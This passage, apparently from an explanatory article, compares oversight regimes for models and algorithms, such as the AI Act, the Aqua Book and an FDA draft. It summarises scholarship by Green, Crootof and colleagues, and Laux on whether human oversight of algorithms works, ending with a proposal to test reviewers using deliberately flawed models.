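| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use | People with suitable competence, training and authority | That overseers can understand, override and stop the system |
| Aqua Book (2015) | Throughout the project | Analysts and a separate assurer | That the analysis is correct and fit for its purpose |
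| FDA draft on AI for drugs (2025) | Plan before testing, decision on adequacy afterwards | The company, with FDA assessment | That the model is credible for a defined use |
| Health-economic guidance | Concept, data and results | People with expertise in the problem | That structure, data, problem and results agree with current knowledge |

### Do oversight rules work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably provide the required oversight, and that the policies can therefore make a faulty algorithm seem safe and let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

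Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve these justifications before the agency adopts the algorithm. His criticism is about government decisions, such as those in criminal justice, where officials may handle many cases quickly. An ecologist with a day to examine one model is in a better position, although the studies of error-finding suggest that she would also miss many errors.

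Other scholars agree with much of this but still see a role for human oversight. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that correcting errors is only one of several reasons to involve a person. Others include taking responsibility, justifying a decision and slowing the process down. They want lawmakers to specify the intended role, because each requires different skills and conditions. By this reasoning, a senior ecologist could sensibly sign a release just to be answerable for it.

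Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight to allow for the possibility that overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives. His principles include collective decisions and limited terms for overseers. A modelling team could apply them by using two reviewers and replacing one from time to time.

These replies do not meet Green's demand for evidence, which a modelling team could meet more easily than most government agencies. Before relying on an ecologist's approval, the team could give her a mix of sound models and a few with planted structural flaws, then publish how many of each she rejected.
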